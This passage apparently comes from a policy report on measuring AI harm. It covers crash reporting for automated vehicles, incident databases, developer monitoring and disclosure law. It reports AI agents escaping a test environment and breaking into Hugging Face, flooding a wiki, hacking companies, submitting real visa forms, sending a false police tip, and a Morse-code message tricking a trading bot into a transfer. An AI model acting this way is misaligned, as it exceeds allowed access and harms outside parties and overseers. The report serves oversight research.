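The number of users is almost certainly too high. Elsewhere in the paper, Mengesha and colleagues say that 249 million American adults use the internet, so nearly all of them would have had to use a chatbot every week. People who use both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were probably counted twice.

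OpenAI's 0.15% is also uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't affect the main result. If the true figure were twice as high, the numbers of relevant and harmful conversations would both double, so the harmful share would stay the same. The fall to 0.56 depends almost entirely on the last assumption, that chatbots went from responding badly 60% of the time to 8% of the time.

That assumption is weak in two ways. First, OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, and models probably do better in ordinary ones, so 2.4 million and 4 million may be much too high. Second, nobody knows whether other companies' chatbots improved at the same time. If they did not improve at all, and OpenAI's tests reflect how its models behave with real users, harm per conversation would still have fallen, but only to about 70% of its earlier level.

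Mengesha and colleagues also simulated how errors in the estimates might affect the classification. They assumed that the true amount of harm could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, with a narrower range for exposure. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. It treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the researchers calculated both from the same number of users, so it probably exaggerates the uncertainty from these errors. It does not test whether OpenAI's figures apply to other chatbots.

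For crashes of automated vehicles, which companies must report by law, the same method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. It could not classify cyberattacks on banks or deepfake investment scams. Even a confident classification of "mitigating" does not measure total harm, and in this example an estimated 1.6 million more conversations went wrong in 2025 than in 2024.

### What the collections are good for

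One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, even if the collection it comes from is unrepresentative. For example, AIID includes the case of an Australian patient whose doctor's AI note-taking software reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to her medical record. Few people would have thought to look for this kind of error, but a hospital that uses similar software can now check its own records for it.

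The collections can also set a lower bound on harm, but only after someone has read the entries. For the self-harm question, a language model found eight matching entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly ten times as many. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Many of these cases come from lawsuits, so even the lower bound depends on whether the allegations are true.

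A public count of AI incidents is a lower bound, and it can be far below the true number. Between May and July 2026, AIID added 11 incidents in its category for AI agents and cybersecurity. In September, Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, according to Marcus (2026) in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies' systems, so many would count as near misses at most, but hardly any had reached the public record.

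The most useful part of an entry is often the description of what happened. In May 2026, an X user reportedly sent a message in Morse code that tricked a trading bot linked to Grok into transferring $200,000 in digital tokens. After reading this, anyone who runs a similar bot could screen messages after decoding them, limit the size of transfers, or require a person to approve large ones. Transfer limits and human approval would also work against a trick that nobody has tried yet.

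## What has compulsory crash reporting for automated vehicles achieved?

Automated vehicles are the main exception to this reliance on news reports. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes involving their vehicles. This is the nearest existing test of the road safety method on AI, because companies must fill in a standard form by a fixed deadline, whether or not a journalist notices the crash. The reports have led to investigations and a recall. But companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so no one can calculate a harm rate from the reports alone.

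### What companies must report

The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system (ADAS) steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact to the end of the crash. Without the 30-second margin, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

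NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 ADAS |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with someone on foot, a bicycle or a motorcycle | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
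| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and it must report even if it has not yet verified the facts. Companies can face fines of up to $27,874 a day for late or untruthful reports. They can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

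When these rules took effect in June 2025, NHTSA removed a one-day deadline for some reports and added the $1,000 threshold. It also stopped requiring empty monthly reports and multiple companies' reports of the same crash. The threshold mostly removes minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. A fall in the total number of ADS reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules alone, but counts of deaths and air bag deployments should still be comparable with those from before the change.

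The order is still temporary and runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the information. The last approval, in March 2023, was for three years, and NHTSA asked for three more in a notice published in May, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency was also planning to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but had not yet proposed one.

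### Crash counts without miles

The May notice lists 106 named companies and estimates that they will report about 3,704 Level 2 crashes and 5,425 ADS crashes a year. Nearly half of the ADS reports are monthly ones about less serious crashes, which makers of Level 2 systems do not have to report. Those makers also miss some of the serious crashes. The lower Level 2 count is therefore not evidence that driver assistance is safer.

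A robotaxi company owns its cars and their sensors, so it learns of almost every crash. Level 2 systems are mostly in private cars, some of which send the manufacturer little or no data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to identify and report crashes wherever they have the technical means to detect them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that, under the present rule, a manufacturer that gets better at detecting crashes will appear to have more of them.

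Consumer Reports also objects that companies can hide the written account of a crash, which is often the most useful part for researchers. When companies hide the software version, outsiders cannot tell whether an update made the car safer.

IIHS, the road safety institute funded by insurers, has called for national reporting of mileage as well as crashes. NHTSA declined to add mileage. It sees the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation, and it argues that routine reporting would add to the burden on companies.

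Reporting mileage would add little work for robotaxi companies. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report ADS crashes. If each also filed a monthly mileage figure, and each filing took two hours, the same as a crash report, the total would be about 1,600 hours a year. That would add 8% to the 19,208 hours NHTSA estimates for the whole programme. The objection that reporting mileage is too much work is stronger for Level 2 systems, because some manufacturers probably don't know how far their customers drive with the system on.

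Calculating a crash rate therefore requires mileage from another source, and that mileage must cover the same driving as the crashes. California collects both crash reports and mileage from companies that test self-driving cars there. Abraham and colleagues used the state's mileage, 23.4 million miles over the four years to November 2024, to calculate a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. They call this comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But they urge caution because their incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which includes near misses, and because some happened outside California, so the mileage does not cover them.

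Some questions can be answered without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix for human drivers. If crashes at junctions make up a smaller share for automated vehicles, their rate has fallen by more than the overall crash rate. But the comparison can't show whether crashes have become more or less common overall, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became twice as common.

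### Avride's lane changes

Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, reported a series of similar crashes under the order. NHTSA watched video of each crash and opened an investigation on 6 May 2026. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, from a fleet of about 200 cars, with one alleged minor injury. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit objects that partly blocked the lane, each time with an operator in the driver's seat.

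Even if the investigators had known the mileage, a rate based on 16 crashes would have had an error of 25%. They didn't need a rate, because the crashes, like the cases of children killed by air bags, were similar enough to show what was going wrong.

In June, NHTSA asked Avride for more information. The company reviewed the crashes together with its own records of near misses and of occasions when the software had disengaged, and in August it recalled 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride wrote, the software could steer into the next lane without leaving enough room, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to react. (Avride puts the number of incidents behind the investigation at 21, not 16.)

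Avride made most of the repairs before NHTSA's investigation. It released three updates between January and March, and every car had them by 27 April, nine days before the investigation began. The formal recall and one further update, which warns the operator of a likely collision, came afterward. NHTSA's questions may have prompted that update, but Avride might have made all these changes anyway. The case is good evidence that crash reports can reveal a defect to a regulator, but much weaker evidence that they prevent crashes.

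The recall also covers only the sideways movements, although NHTSA had listed problems with slow or stopped traffic and stationary objects too. Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage, according to The Machine Record, an online register of such cases. That may be true, but nobody can confirm it from the public crash reports without knowing the mileage.

### Waymo and the school buses

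On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car hit nobody, so the order did not require Waymo to report the incident. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar events had probably already happened.

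The fault came from a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses, and this had caused no known trouble with school buses until the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the release spread in mid-September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had a correction by 17 November. When Waymo filed a recall in December, it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

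Going from a widespread fault to a repair in every car took two months, far less time than with the air bag, but it is less clear that the repair worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that schools in Austin recorded five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigation board, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Correcting how the car plans its movements would not prevent an error by the remote assistant.

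In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, with most of the incidents happening after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

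Neither fact shows whether the repair helped. To judge that, we would need to know how often Waymos meet stopped school buses, and nobody has published that number. If there were 5 violations in 10,000 meetings before the repair and 15 in 60,000 after it, three quarters of the violations would have come after the repair even though the rate had halved. Waymo's clean period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

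NHTSA has learned of other important failures that did not involve a crash. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars blocking ambulances or entering emergency scenes, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Someone can die because a car blocked an ambulance, even if there was no collision. But in its May notice NHTSA had refused to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden, and said that it also uses complaints and news reports. The agency is now working on tests of how automated vehicles behave and hopes to complete them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

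A fleet operator can also limit exposure to a fault before it has a fix. After Waymo's cars drove into closed motorway construction zones in 2026, the company restricted motorway driving while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi company in the United States whose harm rate outsiders can study in any detail, because it publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The last two columns below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

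| Outcome | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | About 183 | About 1,024 |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | About 80 | About 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | About 3 | About 58 |

The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports under the federal order and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

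Waymo also adjusts for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate from police reports by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. This estimate is national and may be wrong for a particular city. But without the adjustment, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off air bags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

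The 95% figure is imprecise because there were only about three serious crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but deaths are even rarer than serious crashes. At the national average rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, which is far too few for a precise comparison.

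Waymo has an interest in the result and supplies the mileage itself, but it publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports it uses so that others can repeat the work. IIHS made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, using crash accounts from about 50 million driverless miles. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower than that of human drivers, based on 64 crashes. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

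Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the difference from IIHS's 35% must come from what each counted, since a crash can be serious enough for a police report without hurting anyone. Waymo's adjustment for dangerous streets may also contribute to the difference. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of the advantage depends on the method.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the IIHS study. During the study period, Waymo's cars did not use motorways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole advantage, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who are just as vulnerable whether or not the car has a passenger. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only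 on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

Insurance claims provide a check independent of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Older human-driven cars therefore explain very little of the difference.

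### Does a software release restart the evidence?

Those 271 million miles were driven with many versions of the software. If an assessor accepted only evidence from the current version, the count would return to zero with every release. This matters less for a large fleet, which accumulates miles quickly. Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, so it would drive about 32 million miles with a release that stayed in use for eight weeks.

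| Outcome | Expected in 32 million miles at Waymo's average rate | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 21 | 121 |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 9 | 52 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.4 | 7 |

If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, injury crashes would rise from about three a week to 15, and Waymo would notice within a week or two. For serious injuries, by the rule of three, about 14 million miles without one would show that a release is safer than the human benchmark, and the cars drive that far in less than four weeks. But if an update doubled Waymo's own rate of serious injuries, the expected number of them in eight weeks would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and nobody could detect that change from the crashes.

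Evidence from older versions can help if the versions are similar. An earlier study found that Waymo's vehicles had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles, compared with 82% fewer now. Those miles make up less than 3% of the present total, so the two figures are almost independent. The researchers have since refined the human benchmark and Waymo has added cities, so the close match may be partly luck. It still suggests that the overall advantage has lasted through many updates, so an analyst could reasonably give the older miles substantial weight.

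The school bus fault shows the limits of that argument. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about two months and perhaps 17 million miles. It introduced a dangerous behaviour that caused no collisions, so even perfect crash data would not have revealed it. Evidence about overall injury rates still applies after a new release, but evidence about a particular behaviour may not. If an update changes how the car interprets a school bus, a record of stopping correctly under the previous version is weak evidence about the new one. Waymo could test for this by replaying earlier encounters with school buses in simulation before each release.

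### Why chatbots are harder to measure

A chatbot company has, in principle, a complete record of its exposure, because every conversation passes through its computers, but it usually doesn't learn the outcome. A car's sensors record when and where a collision happens. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, however, the patient may fall ill a week later and never tell the company, and a doctor who treats the patient may not know a chatbot was involved.

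Level 2 systems are an intermediate case. The harm is still a crash, but the manufacturer may not hear of it or know whether the system was on. Ford, for example, did not learn of one death for a month, even though it had a legal duty to report and investigators had a wreck to examine.

Driving also has a human benchmark. Police forces have recorded crashes for decades, and public agencies estimate mileage, so analysts can compare the safety of robotaxis with that of human drivers. The equivalent for chatbots would be how often friends, doctors or search engines give harmful advice in similar conversations, which no public register records.

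Finally, people outside the company can see how an automated vehicle behaves on the road. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district used them to keep counting violations after Waymo had announced its repair. Usually only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, and the user may be the person least able to recognise that an answer was harmful.

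## Who holds the data on AI harm, and what must they disclose?

AI developers can usually read their chatbots' conversations, and they hold most of the data that public incident collections lack, including figures for exposure. They publish little of it. The European Union and California now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, but the thresholds are high. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

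### What developers can see

A company that runs a model on its own computers keeps logs and knows how many people use each version, how often, and roughly what for. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of monitoring: filters screen requests and answers in real time, slower programs recheck whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically search the stored logs for problems the filters missed. These layers record failed attempts at misuse. A public database can list a scam only after someone notices it, but a developer can count the people who asked for help with a scam and were refused, and can see which accounts keep trying.

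Logs can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI has used AI models to read users' replies for signs that the chatbot had just done something wrong. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who tried out a model built for long tasks before its release saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to write new tests.

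Developers still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers cannot monitor copies of open-weight models that others run privately. The evidence about a single harm may also be split between organisations. For example, a bank knows how much a customer lost to a fraudster but not which model wrote the fraudster's messages. The model's developer may have those messages without knowing that anyone lost money.

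### What they choose to publish

In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a policy on reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published the policy on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

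A few days earlier, other outsiders had revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Google was also slow to disclose an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

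OpenAI published six reports in one day because it had just adopted a policy of publishing them, so their timing doesn't show that its models had suddenly become worse. Other incidents were found only because companies started looking. Matias and Zhang write that after the July break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A chart of all these cases by publication date would appear to show a sudden outbreak in late summer, although some were months old.

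Developers also share some information only with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. It was unclear how much the companies used the agreement.

### What the law requires

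The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants (Article 73). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, the most advanced models of their time.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" with a very powerful general-purpose model | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No | Yes |
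| AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No | Mostly postponed |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Yes |
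| RAISE Act | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | No | No, it starts in 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 73 of the Act has little effect so far because the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. Illinois has a law similar to New York's, and both start in 2027.

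The EU defines a serious incident by its result. The AI system must have led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition has four parts:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury.
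- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. It does not count if the model does so in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

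Only the last part covers events in which nobody has yet come to harm.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Most of the state's definition covers only incidents that cause death or injury, and this one caused neither.

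OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that this one was, because it arguably caused none of the four harms in the EU definition. Cybersecurity breaches count under the Commission's guidance, but that guidance is not binding.

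Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points to another gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so the duty to report may not have applied to the models involved.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Its powers go beyond requiring companies to report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information from a developer, examine a model directly and ask for its source code, and that companies face fines if they refuse.

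A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. The company had not reported the German wiki either, so the regulator received a formal report on only one of these three episodes. The omissions may well have been lawful, since the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. But a count of formal reports would have left out incidents that newspapers had already covered.

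### The visa forms and the White House

Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that this happened once in May and 19 times in August. Nobody had processed the applications by the time they came to light. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, disclosed it publicly in October, and changed how it runs such tests.

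The White House responded through its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created on 4 October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the administration now expected developers to report incidents. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, developers had to report them immediately, and the task force called this "not optional".

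A company would probably not break any law by refusing. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. A bill called FRONTIER would create such a duty. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would combine incident reporting with independent audits and override some state laws.

Within days of the task force's demand, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a "control incident", the main term defined, occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes attacks in which an outsider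 tricks the agent. The agencies also invite reports of near misses, which they define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa forms case would probably qualify as a control incident, although it falls far below California's threshold.

Anthropic disclosed another case at the same time, in which one of its models had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline, even though the police had held the false tip for more than two months. A legal deadline shortens only the delay after discovery, while the delay before discovery depends on how well the company monitors its models.

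### What investors hear

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to describe, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether AI incidents appear in these filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

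| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies did disclose tended to have cost them money or led to formal proceedings. They included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise.

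The search seems to have missed few disclosures, since Chincholikar and Chawla found no others when they read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the sample, but leaving out the five companies with the most incidents changes the result only slightly. The study does not show that anyone broke the law, because an incident can harm somebody badly without mattering to investors. It also excludes private companies, including some of the most important developers.

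*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied an easier test to the filings, checking only whether a company had ever mentioned the type of risk involved in an incident. For half of 1,901 incidents, it had not. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. Alphabet's filings, for example, mentioned the type of risk involved when its chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

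More disclosure of this kind may not help much. The share of large American companies that name AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Mentions of cybersecurity risk also rose after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies began to mention the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it, and the warnings became a poorer guide to later breaches. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and errors that affect many customers. Filings would then cover more individual events, but still only those that matter to investors.

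### Learning and blame

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It distinguishes systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies to account. Few systems do both well, because people who fear a fine are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes.

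An accountability system needs a clear threshold for disclosure, since companies will use any gap. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

A high reporting threshold excludes most of the evidence available for learning. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would cover the visa forms and remove the doubt about unreleased models. Wei and Heim are more cautious about requiring such reports. Near-miss systems in other industries are mostly voluntary, and researchers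 agree that they should not punish the people who report.

Confidentiality has helped aviation collect over two million safety reports since 1975. Pilots and others send the reports to NASA, which removes the senders' names, and the aviation regulator cannot normally use the reports to punish them. American railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI may be more like the railways than aviation, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical details.

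GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Companies might want this protection because, as Hoefer explains, a report that sets out what failed and when the engineers knew about it is useful to other developers, but also to anyone suing the company. But a careless company could use a quick report to escape responsibility. A narrower protection, covering the report itself but not the conduct it describes, would leave victims free to sue on other evidence.

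Neither confidentiality nor a safe harbour ensures that a company investigates itself thoroughly. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face break-in and let outsiders investigate it, but GovAI says the limited scope left important questions unanswered. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications between agents as early as May and had let training continue. GovAI therefore wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that developers make the fixes they planned. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed a permanent investigation agency, along with mandatory, voluntary and public reporting channels.

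Most of this debate leaves out exposure, meaning how much people use the models. Wei and Heim list seven features of a reporting system and GovAI makes seven recommendations, but none of these 14 items covers exposure.

### The case against wider duties

Sidhu and colleagues warn that monitoring already produces more alerts than people can easily check. Suppose a chatbot is used ten million times a day and one use in a million is harmful. A monitor that catches nine in ten harmful uses and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones would raise about 10,000 alerts a day, of which nine would be real. If the developer had to report every alert, the regulator would receive over 3.6 million reports a year, of which about one in 1,100 would be real.

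Reporting only confirmed cases would solve the regulator's problem, but developers would have to pay to check them, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Matias and Zhang worry that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they suggest shared infrastructure that would make reporting cheaper.

Privacy is a stronger objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and they can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Security can also be a reason to withhold information, because a detailed account of how someone got around a model's safeguards may help others do the same. Wei and Heim add that developers can often patch an ordinary security flaw, but a model's bad behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. A published method might therefore keep working for some time.

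These are good reasons to keep raw conversations and attack methods confidential, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. Publishing the number of conversations that each model version handled last month would identify nobody and help no attacker, though companies may consider that number a commercial secret.

### Rates or alarms?

Reports made under the current rules can alert people to individual incidents, but nobody could use them to calculate an incident rate, because none of the four duties in the table makes developers report usage alongside incidents. Fischer and Presta write that no escape so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. A year without reports would be weak evidence that critical incidents are rare.

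Incident disclosures are still useful as warnings. Anthropic's disclosures led to new federal guidance within about a week, and any developer that tests agents on practice websites can now check what those agents do when a page fails to load.

To calculate rates, a regulator would need each developer to regularly report totals for every model version, covering its use, the alerts raised and the failures confirmed. Auditors could check a random sample of alerts instead of all of them. In the example above, a sample of 100,000 from the year's alerts would contain about 90 real cases, enough to estimate how many harmful uses the monitor caught, with an error of about 11%. Auditors could estimate how many it missed by testing it on known examples. The AI Office could perhaps request such figures under its existing powers, much as NHTSA can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation.

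This would measure how often models misbehave. To find out how often this harms people, someone would have to combine the developers' figures with records from hospitals, banks and police forces, which these reporting duties do not cover.

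## What happens to harm statistics when attackers adapt?

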